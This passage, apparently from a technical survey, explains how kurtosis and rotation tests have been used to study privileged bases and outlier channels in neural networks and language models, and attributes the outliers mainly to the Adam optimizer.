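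Duembgen (2024), in *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, describes the typical projection when the lengths vary as a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads. Such a mixture has heavy tails in every direction, as in the earlier example with a few very long tokens.

Independent component analysis (ICA), which signal-processing researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s, uses the same idea to undo mixing. Several microphones in a room each record a different blend of the same voices, and ICA tries to recover the separate voices by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings. A short calculation shows why this can work. Let $s_1, \dots, s_d$ be independent signals with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa_i$, and let $y = \sum_i u_i s_i$ be their projection onto a direction $u$ of length 1. In the expansion of $y^4$, only the terms with even powers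 survive averaging:

$$\mathbb E[y^4] = \sum_i u_i^4\,(\kappa_i + 3) + 3\sum_{i\neq j} u_i^2u_j^2 = 3 + \sum_i u_i^4\,\kappa_i.$$

The second step uses $\left(\sum_i u_i^2\right)^2 = 1$. The excess kurtosis of the mixture is therefore $\sum_i u_i^4\kappa_i$. If every $\kappa_i$ is positive, this is largest when all the weight in $u$ is on the signal with the highest kurtosis.

The 1,000 sparse channels in the earlier example each had a kurtosis of 30, or an excess kurtosis of 27. If they are independent, an equal mixture of ten has an excess kurtosis of 2.7, and a random direction through all 1,000 averages 0.08. Random directions make a useful baseline because mixing hides sparse signals. ICA and projection pursuit can select any direction, but the question for a neural network is narrower. It is whether sparse signals line up with axes that are fixed in advance, and a signal can be sparse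 yet lie far from all of them.

### Kurtosis in the study of the visual system

Neuroscientists used kurtosis to study the visual cortex, where the individual neurons serve as the axes. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, applied model visual codes to 55 natural scenes and measured the kurtosis of the responses. Kurtosis was highest when the bandwidths of the code matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Field took this as a sign that the visual system favors sparse codes, in which a cell is nearly silent most of the time and occasionally responds strongly. Critics later replied that natural images might produce high kurtosis even if sparseness had not shaped the cells.

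"Sparse" also had two meanings in this field. Lifetime sparseness describes one neuron's responses to many images and corresponds to within-axis kurtosis. Population sparseness describes many neurons' responses to one image and corresponds to per-token kurtosis. In 2001, vision researchers measured both in several biologically inspired codes and found no correlation between them. Codes built from small striped filters, which resemble cells in the visual cortex, had high lifetime kurtosis but fairly low population sparseness. Principal components, the directions along which the images vary most, had the highest population sparseness, probably because the first few respond strongly to almost every image. This concentrates each response in a few components without making any single component sparse across images. Outlier channels in language models would later also produce high per-token kurtosis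 without high within-axis kurtosis.

### Judging neurons by eye

Early researchers usually studied what a neuron in an image classifier responded to by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for a common theme. If $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation vector for image $x$, this method selects the images with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where $e_i$ is the direction of axis $i$. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether the neuron's axis was special by replacing $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and selecting images in the same way.

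Szegedy and colleagues ran the comparison on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, using images held out from training. In both networks, the images that most activated a random direction seemed to share a theme, just as those for a single neuron did. In the digit network, one neuron responded most to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded most to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the natural basis was no better than a random one for inspecting the layer, and that the space as a whole carried the meaning.

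This was a judgment by eye on a handful of examples, with no score and no count of how often each kind of direction looked meaningful. Some of the themes were also loose. One neuron's theme was "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and a viewer who accepts descriptions containing "or" can probably find one for many sets of digits.

There is also reason to expect coherent images from a random direction even if the neurons are special. If a network places two images close together, they have similar values along every direction, because their projections onto a unit vector cannot differ by more than the distance between them. If a layer groups images of dogs, the images with the highest values along a random direction may well all be dogs. Rotation leaves these distances unchanged, so a test that mainly detects such groups will give similar results in any basis.

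### Counting matches to labeled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with a fixed scoring rule. They assembled a set of images in which annotators had marked 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, objects and scenes, most of them down to the pixel. For each unit of a network they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions, and highlighted the regions above that level. They then compared those regions with the regions marked for each concept:

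$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in at least one region}},$$

where both areas are sums over the whole dataset and IoU stands for intersection over union. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. This is a lenient bar, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of networks. Their score for a layer was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

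The rotation test used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. It multiplied their activations by a random rotation $Q$ and counted detectors again. It also applied fractional rotations $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The number of concepts detected fell as the rotation grew, and after the full rotation it was 80% lower than in the native basis.

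Rotating the layer loses no information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that a network could learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concepts fell in both.

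AlexNet uses ReLU, which singles out the axes before the network has learned anything. But detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps, so ReLU alone does not explain them. Adding batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activations over a batch of images, left accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% against 50.0%) but substantially reduced the number of concepts the units detected. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalization lets the network rotate the axes more easily during training.

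### Why the two tests disagreed

Differences between the networks probably do not explain the disagreement, since both groups tested AlexNet, and the object-trained version in the longer study also lost detectors under rotation. The tests measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations, and noted that these reveal little about how a network handles its other inputs. A unit's intersection over union also falls when the unit responds to other things or misses examples of the concept.

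Zhou and colleagues show a case where inspecting a direction's top images and scoring it over the whole dataset give different results. After rotation, one direction's top images all appear to show heads, so it looks like a good head detector. But its score over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best head detector among the original units. A random direction can therefore have top images that all show one concept while matching that concept poorly on other images.

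The count includes only concepts on the list, so a rotated direction that responds to something a person could name but the annotators never marked adds nothing to it. The 80% drop is therefore specific to this vocabulary and threshold, and the remaining 20% shows that random directions do sometimes match a concept. But *Network Dissection* scored the original and rotated axes with the same list and rule, so the drop is good evidence that many labeled concepts lay unusually close to this layer's axes. The paper measured meaning directly, whereas kurtosis would have shown only that the axes were statistically unusual.

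That left open whether the network depended on those units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) tested this in image classifiers by removing single units and measuring the effect on accuracy. Language-model researchers soon ran similar experiments, but chose which channels to remove by magnitude.

### Extreme channels in language models

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer trained to fill in masked words. Its base version has a residual stream of 768 channels. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for channels whose LayerNorm gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Only channels 308 and 381 in the base model met this criterion. Their activations were abnormally large on up to 95% of tokens.

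Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, reached the same kind of channel from a puzzle about word similarity. Researchers often compare two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity, and in the late layers of transformers almost any two tokens came out as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into one term per channel,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_j \frac{u_j v_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

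and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, another 768-channel model, a single channel supplied more than 99% of the average similarity. In the next-to-last layer of GPT-2, three channels together supplied 81%. The older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe, which do not come from transformers, had no channel above about 11%.

These channels also largely determined the cosine similarities between tokens. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one channel from XLNet's final layer, the similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained only 3% of the variance in the original similarities. Rescaling every channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word meaning in nearly all layers. The ordinary channels evidently held most of the useful information about meaning, which a few very large channels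 obscured in the cosine similarities. The large channels responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the text.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, found the same channels while trying to compress BERT. Storing only the weights in 8 bits did no harm, but storing both weights and activations in 8 bits lowered the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 83.06 to 71.03. They then kept one type of activation at a time at full precision, and performance recovered most when they chose the residual stream just after the MLP. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, doing so raised accuracy from 42.67% to 82.56%, close to the unquantized model's 84.91%. In that part of the stream, a few channels repeatedly held values more than six standard deviations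 from the mean, often at the token that separates two sentences. Bondarenko and colleagues suspected that these values helped attention heads contribute nothing when no update was useful.

### Larger models and the threshold of 6

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tracked outlier channels in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters. The models came from three training frameworks, which made a software bug an unlikely cause. A channel counted as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. Dettmers and colleagues chose the magnitude threshold because storing values that large in higher precision stopped the damage from 8-bit quantization. They set the other two limits so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had exactly one outlier channel.

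As model size increased from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, all of them in only 6 channels.

Dettmers and colleagues called this jump a phase shift, but the same shares grew smoothly when plotted against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A fixed cutoff can make steady growth look abrupt, because a channel that rises only from 5.9 to 6.1 is newly counted as an outlier. Unlike kurtosis, the outlier count also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves the model's output unchanged but can push more channels past the cutoff.

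Ordinary 8-bit quantization raised the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of the quantized model half its size. Keeping the outlier channels, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits and everything else in 8 bits brought the perplexity back to 12.45.

### Setting the channels to zero

Kovaleva and colleagues tested how much the models relied on their outlier channels by setting the corresponding LayerNorm gains and offsets to zero in every layer. The table gives the loss on masked words after this change and, as a control, after the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen channels.

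| Model | Outlier channels | Original loss | Outliers set to zero | Random channels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

BERT-base also lost up to 44 points on individual GLUE tasks when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both channels after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. When they disabled the channels before fine-tuning, the model lost no more than 3 points on any task, apparently because it could learn to do the tasks without them.

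Dettmers and colleagues found similar damage in larger models. Zeroing at most 7 outlier channels raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000% and cut the average top attention probability from about 40% to about 20%. Zeroing 7 random channels raised perplexity by 0.1%.

Timkey and van Schijndel's results seem to contradict this. They zeroed channels in the last four layers, one layer at a time, and zeroing those that dominated cosine similarity in XLNet and GPT-2 barely changed the predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled a channel in all layers at once. They also found that BERT's performance fell only a little when they changed just the last layer, and fell further as they included earlier layers. An outlier channel can therefore strongly affect the computation inside a model even if it has little effect on the final step that turns activations into predictions.

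Comparison with random channels also exaggerates how much information the outliers carry. Zeroing a channel whose value stays near 50 moves every activation vector by about 50, compared with perhaps 1 for an ordinary channel. Later layers have adapted to the large value, so removing it can badly damage the model's performance even if the value is the same for every token. Dettmers and colleagues found that almost all outliers in a given channel had the same sign, which is consistent with the channel having a large constant component. Replacing the channel with its average value would be a fairer test of whether its variation matters.

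### Large features that stay in one channel

The size of these channels was hard to reconcile with the rotation argument for the residual stream, which implies that a large feature should be spread over all the channels.

Timkey and van Schijndel found the most extreme case in XLNet's final layer, where channel 667 had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A token with these typical values has a per-token kurtosis of about 747, where the maximum possible is 768. A feature of length 180 in a random direction would contribute about 6.5 to a typical channel and about 22 to the largest. The probability that a random direction would be at least as concentrated in one channel as this vector is below 1 in $10^{700}$.

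LayerNorm's gains and offsets offer a partial explanation for the outlier channels. XLNet and BERT apply them directly to the residual stream, so training can enlarge a channel by changing only its gain and offset. Kovaleva and colleagues attributed BERT's outliers to these parameters. But GPT-2 normalizes only the copy of the stream that enters each block. It applies no gains to the stream itself between blocks, and the stream still had three dominant channels.

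The positions of the outliers looked arbitrary. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base with identical configurations had outliers in different channels and with different signs. When they trained a smaller BERT, an outlier began to emerge after about 50,000 steps, and the model ended up with one outlier channel where the published version had two. Positions can be expected to vary, because renumbering the channels does not change the architecture or how it learns. But renumbering only moves a large value from one channel to another, so it does not explain why training kept putting that value in one or a few channels when the model could have computed the same function with it spread across all of them.

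## 2023: kurtosis as a test for special axes in the residual stream

The outlier channels that Dettmers (2022) described in *llm int8 and emergent features* led Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic to ask what the large values represent and why they stay in single channels. Their March 2023 study addressed the second question.

### Counting outliers

The model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 channels. Elhage and colleagues ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 131,000 tokens in all, and counted the channels in each layer whose absolute value exceeded 6 at least once. The count grew with depth, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 such channels, or 2% to 5% of the total. Dettmers and colleagues had found far fewer outlier channels, but their stricter rule required more than a single extreme value.

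Other thresholds gave Elhage and colleagues similar results, but they still wanted a measure that didn't depend on choosing one. A count above a fixed cutoff changes with the scale of the activations. If a channel's values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that any of 131,000 independent values exceeds 6 in magnitude is about 1 in 4,000. If the standard deviation is 1.4, the chance is about 90%. Making all of a layer's activations 40% larger could therefore turn almost all of its channels into outliers when almost none were before, without changing how the channels compare with one another. Every block adds to the residual stream, so its vectors usually get longer with depth, which may explain some of the growth in the count.

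### Why a random orientation gives 3

Elhage and colleagues settled on per-token kurtosis and argued that it should be 3 in a model with no privileged basis. The argument starts from one feature. If nothing distinguishes the axes, the feature's direction should be a random one. The standard way to draw a random direction in $d$ dimensions is to draw $d$ independent numbers from a standard Gaussian and divide the resulting vector by its length. This works because the joint density of the $d$ numbers is proportional to

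$$e^{-(g_1^2 + \dots + g_d^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the length of the vector, so every direction is equally likely. Most other distributions fail here. Independent numbers drawn evenly between −1 and 1 fill a cube, for example, and directions toward its corners come up too often.

The $d$ components of the feature's direction therefore look like $d$ draws from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The activation vector $h$ is a sum over features, each with a strength $x_i$, so its value on axis $j$ is

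$$h_j = \sum_i x_i\, w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the component of feature $i$'s direction on that axis. For any one token, the strengths are fixed numbers. A Gaussian number times a constant is still Gaussian, and so is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers. Each $h_j$ is therefore Gaussian, with the same variance $\sum_i x_i^2/d$ on every axis. One token's vector amounts to $d$ draws from a single Gaussian, whose fourth moment is three times its squared variance, and Elhage and colleagues averaged over many tokens to estimate the ratio accurately. The argument applies to the coordinates of one vector at a time. The vectors of different tokens can form a cloud of any shape.

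The argument doesn't need the feature directions to be independent, although the step that adds up the features assumes that they are. Independence is doubtful in a trained network, where the directions for French and Spanish text, for example, are probably closer together than chance would put them. It is enough to assume that the whole set of directions, with the angles between them fixed, has a random orientation relative to the axes. Then $h$ itself points in a random direction, and its expected kurtosis is the $3d/(d+2)$ derived earlier, however many features there are and however much they overlap.

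The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far from 3, and Elhage and colleagues describe them as "wildly non-Gaussian". After they applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3. Nearly any set of vectors would give this result after a random rotation, so it mainly confirms that the measurement works. The evidence about the network is the difference in kurtosis before and after the rotation.

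A few unusual tokens also couldn't have produced a very large gap. Kurtosis can't exceed 1,280 in this model, and only one token in 1,024 is the first of its sequence. If every first token reached that maximum and every other token had a kurtosis of 3, the average would be only about 4.2.

The blog post *Residual Streams* repeated the comparison on two public language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Kurtosis was high in the native basis of both models and about 3 after a random rotation. It was already high in the embeddings, before any block had written to the stream.

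### High kurtosis and aligned features

A kurtosis far above 3 is strong evidence that the axes are not randomly oriented relative to the data. A value of 3 does not show that they are randomly oriented, because aligned features with Gaussian strengths would also give a value of 3. Elhage and colleagues add that features are probably sparse, in which case aligned features would raise the kurtosis.

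Sparse features may raise kurtosis only slightly, however. Suppose each channel carries one feature of its own, which is active on 10% of tokens with Gaussian strength and supplies a tenth of the channel's variance. Many randomly oriented features supply the rest. The aligned feature has an excess kurtosis of 27, which the mixing formula from independent component analysis multiplies by $0.1^2$ to give 0.27, so the channel values have a kurtosis of 3.27. Comparing them with a rotated copy would still detect the difference. But 3.27 is much lower than the 11.2 in the earlier example, where one channel had an uninformative constant offset of 10.

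Kurtosis therefore can't establish that features lie along the axes, whether it is high or close to 3. de Varda and colleagues later distinguished axes that recur across independently trained models from axes that match a linguistic property, and kurtosis tests for neither. Elhage and colleagues mostly write of "basis-alignment", meaning that the large values occur in particular channels, and their experiments look for the cause.

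### Replacing LayerNorm

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the special axes, because its mean subtraction and per-channel gains depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained a model that instead used RMSNorm with one learned scale for all channels, which removes both dependences.

The new model performed as well as the original. Its kurtosis was broadly similar, and its tails were if anything heavier. Elhage and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm was not causing the outliers.

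Later experiments support the main finding but differ on whether removing per-channel gains raises or lowers kurtosis. Experiments by He and colleagues compared several kinds of normalization in models of about 130 million parameters. All of them produced large outlier channels, and the version with no learned parameters had the highest kurtosis of channel RMS. Kaul and colleagues found that, in models of similar size, replacing per-channel gains with a single shared scale lowered kurtosis from 230 to 140, which is still far above the Gaussian value of 3.

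These experiments show that outliers can form without LayerNorm's dependence on the axes, but they don't rule out an effect of LayerNorm when it is present, because two causes may each be enough alone. When Kaul and colleagues used a version of Adam that works in randomly rotated coordinates, for example, kurtosis fell to 3.0 in the model with a single scale but was 188 with LayerNorm and 381 with per-channel gains. LayerNorm may therefore have contributed to the outliers in the original 2023 model too. Elhage and colleagues could safely conclude only that something else produced them in the modified one.

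### The floating-point hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues credit another explanation to Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein, who speculated that the outliers come from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Computers usually store a network's numbers in 16 or 32 bits, as floating-point numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between representable numbers grow with their size. Between 1,024 and 2,048, the 16-bit format called half precision can represent only whole numbers, so adding 0.3 to 2,000 gives 2,000.

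Keeping large and small features in separate channels might therefore benefit a model. A feature of size 2,000 with its own channel reduces precision only in that channel. If the model spread the same feature evenly over 1,280 channels, it would add or subtract about 56 in each, and half-precision numbers of that size are 1/32 apart. Every channel would then lose some accuracy. The computer rounds in the native basis, so on this account training might favor that basis.

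The first test was the rotation described earlier, applied to the trained model with the modified normalization. If that model had relied on keeping its large values in their own channels, rounding errors should have worsened its performance after the rotation, but the loss barely changed.

This nearly rules out a benefit from the outliers when the finished model runs, but it is weaker evidence about training, when the computer also rounds the gradients. Gradient values can span many orders of magnitude, and Elhage and colleagues thought rounding them might somehow favor the native axes.

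### Training with rotated reads and writes

To test this, they trained two further models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, one rotation $R$ acts on the activations whenever a block reads from the stream, and its transpose acts whenever a block writes back. In the notation used earlier, a block computes

$$h \;\to\; h + R^\top W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}} R h).$$

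In the "independent rotations" model, each read from and write to the residual stream has its own random rotation. Neither change affects which functions the model can represent, because the weight matrix next to each rotation can absorb it. Both models' losses differed slightly from the baseline's during roughly the first billion training tokens, then became essentially the same.

Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis in two places: in the residual stream itself, and just after the rotation, where the activations enter an MLP.

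| Model | Residual stream | Input to the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Small tails, mostly in early layers |

They call the coordinates after the shared rotation the computation basis, because the attention and MLP blocks do their work there. A line of algebra shows what this model tests. Write $z = Rh$ for the stream in the computation basis. Multiplying the update above by $R$ gives

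$$z \;\to\; z + W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}} z),$$

which is the ordinary model. If the embedding and the output matrix get the same treatment, the loss depends on the weights exactly as it does without rotations. The same starting weights and the same data would then lead to the same training run, apart from rounding. The only real difference is that the computer adds up the blocks' outputs in the coordinates of $h$, while the weights have their rows and columns in the coordinates of $z$.

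These two sets of axes differ here, whereas in an ordinary model they coincide and nobody can tell which of them the outliers belong to. If rounding in the running sum created the outliers, they should appear in $h$, but they appeared in $z$. Elhage and colleagues considered this strong evidence against the floating-point hypothesis, and the unchanged loss of the two models moderate evidence against it.

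Rounding could still cause the outliers, because the computer also stores the weights, their gradients and Adam's running averages in the computation basis, and rounding in any of these would produce outliers there. The study's abstract "confidently" rules out floating-point precision as the cause. Its conclusion calls the case against it strong but "not completely airtight", which fits the evidence better.

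### Why the layers have to share a basis

Each block of the independent-rotations model reads along its own axes, and the activations had only small tails along those axes. Elhage and colleagues inferred that a single layer has only a small effect, and that the large outliers come from many layers acting in the same basis.

For an invented example of how this could work, suppose training gives each of 20 blocks a slight tendency to write along axes, and each adds 2 to the same channel, bringing it to 40. If every block instead has its own rotation, each still adds a vector of length 2, but the 20 vectors point in unrelated directions and their sum has a length of only about 9. Along a typical reading axis of any one block, that sum has a component of about 0.25, which is too small to notice. Later blocks also have no common channel to reinforce, because an axis for one block is a random mixture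 of axes for the next.

The experiment shows that no common axis emerged, but individual blocks may still have favored axes of their own, which the two published measurements could miss. Each block in this model writes through a different rotation from any that other blocks read through. If a block wrote a large value along one of its own output axes, that value would look spread across many coordinates, both in the stream and at every MLP's input. The experiment also compares only a model with one basis throughout and a model with a different basis for every read and write. A model in which, say, groups of four layers shared a rotation could have shown how many layers must share a basis before favored axes emerge.

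Because the loss was unchanged, Elhage and colleagues concluded that transformers do not need a privileged basis to train or work well, and that the special axes are more of a side effect. This is compatible with the severe damage that Kovaleva and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues caused by setting outlier channels to zero, because those models had adapted to the channels during training. A model trained differently might have managed without them. The independent-rotations model may still contain a large component in some direction that isn't an axis, which per-token kurtosis would miss. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work without axis alignment, but not whether it can work without the large component.

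### The case against Adam

Adam divides the update for each weight by a separate number, so its effect depends on the axes along which the model stores its weights. With LayerNorm's axis dependence removed and rounding an unlikely cause, Elhage and colleagues regarded Adam as the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation. They provisionally concluded that it was responsible for the special axes.

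*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces Adam's dependence on the basis to the step where it squares each entry of the gradient. Squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no such difference. Adam therefore distinguishes axes from other directions without preferring any particular axis or sign, which fits the arbitrary positions and signs of BERT's outliers.

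The shared-rotation model adds to the argument by elimination direct evidence that the cause of the outliers acts along the axes of the stored weights. Absorbing $R$ into the weight matrices gives an ordinary transformer whose optimizer works in rotated coordinates. In this view, Elhage and colleagues moved the optimizer's axes away from the stream's axes, and the outliers followed the optimizer's axes. He and colleagues compare the experiment with their own runs, in which optimizers that work in rotated coordinates produced much smaller outliers. Adam acts along the axes of the stored weights, but so does the rounding of weights and gradients, so this evidence does not show which of them is the cause.

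Elimination also works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and Elhage and colleagues allow that an unidentified mechanism might play a part. A model that applied dropout to its residual stream, setting random coordinates to zero during training, would have one more operation that depends on the axes. And a component that treats all directions alike can still influence how large the outliers become once something else has picked out the axes. Later work by He and colleagues attributed the extreme outliers in large language models to an interaction between such optimizers and the normalization of each block's input. They saw the effect even with a normalization that has no learned parameters and doesn't depend on the axes.

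The argument also doesn't explain why the special axes take the form of a few very large channels. Once Adam breaks the symmetry, rotation no longer guarantees a kurtosis of 3, but that alone doesn't determine whether the value rises or falls. An optimizer that depended on the axes could just as well have made the coordinates more equal than chance, with a kurtosis below 3. Elhage and colleagues don't explain how dividing by gradient size would concentrate activity in particular channels.

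All of these runs used one model size and the Adam optimizer. Elhage and colleagues mentioned follow-up experiments that could strengthen the case but chose not to pursue them. The most direct was to train the same transformer with SGD. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) later did this with a 12-million-parameter model in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*.

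## 2024 to 2026: the optimizer as a cause of high kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause by ruling out others, but they trained all their models with it. In 2024 two groups trained the same transformer with Adam and with SGD and compared the kurtosis. The comparison is informative because SGD, unlike Adam, is rotation equivariant. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) call an optimizer rotation equivariant if rotating the starting parameters and the loss function together rotates every later step of training in the same way.

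### A single step with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and its gradient is $g = (3, 1)$. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, using the matrix $Q$ from the earlier two-neuron example, the gradient becomes $Qg \approx (1.41, 2.83)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD's step is (−0.3, −0.1) in the original coordinates and about (−0.141, −0.283) in the rotated ones. The second step is $Q$ times the first, so rotating before or after the step leads to the same point. Momentum doesn't change this, because a running average of gradients is a weighted sum, and applying $Q$ to each term gives the same result as applying it to the total.

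Adam's first step divides each gradient entry by its magnitude, so the step is (−0.1, −0.1) in both coordinate systems. Converted back to the original coordinates, the step taken in the rotated ones is (−0.141, 0), which changes only the first parameter, while the step taken in the original coordinates changes both.

The mismatch arises because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. The squared entries of $g$ are (9, 1), and rotating that vector gives about (5.66, 7.07), while rotating $g$ first and then squaring gives (2, 8). The sum of the squared gradient entries is 10 in both coordinate systems, because rotation preserves length. Singh uses this fact in scalar-Adam, which divides every entry by the same number, computed from the mean square. In this example that number is $\sqrt5$ in both coordinate systems, so the step rotates with the gradient.

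Adam does commute with a few rotations. Turning the coordinates by 90 degrees changes the gradient to (−1, 3) and Adam's step to (0.1, −0.1), which is the original step turned by 90 degrees. The step turns with the gradient because this rotation only swaps the two entries and flips a sign.

### What equivariance predicts about kurtosis

*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) applies the idea to the residual stream. Suppose two transformers compute the same function, but one's residual stream is rotated relative to the other's. If both are trained on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay identical under SGD but not under Adam.

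If the starting weights are independent Gaussians and nothing in the architecture depends on the residual axes, any set of starting weights is exactly as likely as its rotated copy. SGD trains the rotated copy into a rotated version of the same final network, so the two trained networks are equally likely too. Over many random starts, the activation vector for a given token therefore points in a uniformly random direction, and its expected kurtosis is the $3d/(d+2)$ derived earlier.

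This prediction holds for any model size, dataset and length of training. It is an average over starting weights, so a single trained network can deviate from it by roughly $\sqrt{24/d}$ if its tokens share a large component. Symmetry does not imply the same result for Adam.

Equivariance also doesn't remove existing outliers. If SGD starts from a network with one huge channel, equivariance implies only that a rotated copy of that network would follow the same training path, rotated.

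### The same small model with Adam and SGD

Caples and Neuhaus reproduced outlier channels in a transformer with only 12 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories, in less than 15 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. With Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose throughout training and ended above 100. They then trained an identical model using SGD with momentum, and its excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout. The small model made this comparison practical, because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

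Matching the loss rules out the possibility that the SGD model had low kurtosis only because it had learned less. Caples and Neuhaus say they "conclusively" show that Adam causes the high kurtosis. Their evidence comes from one model size and one unusually simple dataset, but this matters less for the SGD result, since symmetry implies low kurtosis at any scale. High kurtosis under Adam had also already been observed in much larger models.

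A more serious limitation is that replacing Adam with SGD changes several things at once. SGD doesn't adapt its step sizes to the gradients, and it needs a different learning rate and a much longer run. This model developed outliers under Adam and not under SGD, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened because Adam adapts its step size separately along each coordinate axis, or that Adam would produce outliers in every architecture.

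### Momentum or squared gradients

Kaul and colleagues published a broader comparison in October 2024. They trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of web text, with eight times as many steps for the SGD models. All the models in the table use RMSNorm with a single learned scale and softmax-1, a modified attention function. Lower perplexity is better.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
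|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp is close to Adam without momentum. It divides by a running average of squared gradients but does not average the gradients themselves. Kaul and colleagues attribute the outliers to both of Adam's running averages, but their results point mainly to the average of squared gradients. RMSProp keeps only that average and still reaches a kurtosis of 70.5, while SGD with momentum, which averages only the gradients themselves, stays at 5.0. Momentum can't single out an axis by itself, but it may amplify an effect that the squared gradients start, which would explain why Adam's kurtosis is twice RMSProp's.

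SGD with momentum also reached a lower perplexity than Adam, so low kurtosis need not mean a worse model. Its kurtosis of 5.0 is still above the value of about 3 expected under symmetry. Chance produces deviations of about 0.18 in a stream of 768 channels, which could explain a kurtosis of 3.2 but not 5.0. Some other operation that depends on the axes, such as dropout if the training used it, may have had a small effect.

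### Adam in a rotated basis

OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed to combine Adam's speed with SGD's ordinary activations, keeps Adam's formula but computes it in other coordinates. Before training, it draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each of the model's parameter arrays and keeps it fixed. For each array $\theta$, treated as one long vector, a training step then runs as follows:

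1. Compute the gradient $g$ in the model's own coordinates.
2. Rotate it: $\bar g = Qg$.
3. Update the running average of the gradient, $\bar m \leftarrow \beta_1 \bar m + (1-\beta_1)\,\bar g$.
4. Update the running average of the squared gradient, $\bar v \leftarrow \beta_2 \bar v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^2$, squaring each entry separately.
5. Correct both averages as Adam does, which gives $\hat m$ and $\hat v$.
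6. Compute Adam's usual step, $\bar s = \hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$.
7. Rotate the step back, $s = Q^\top \bar s$, and update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta s$.

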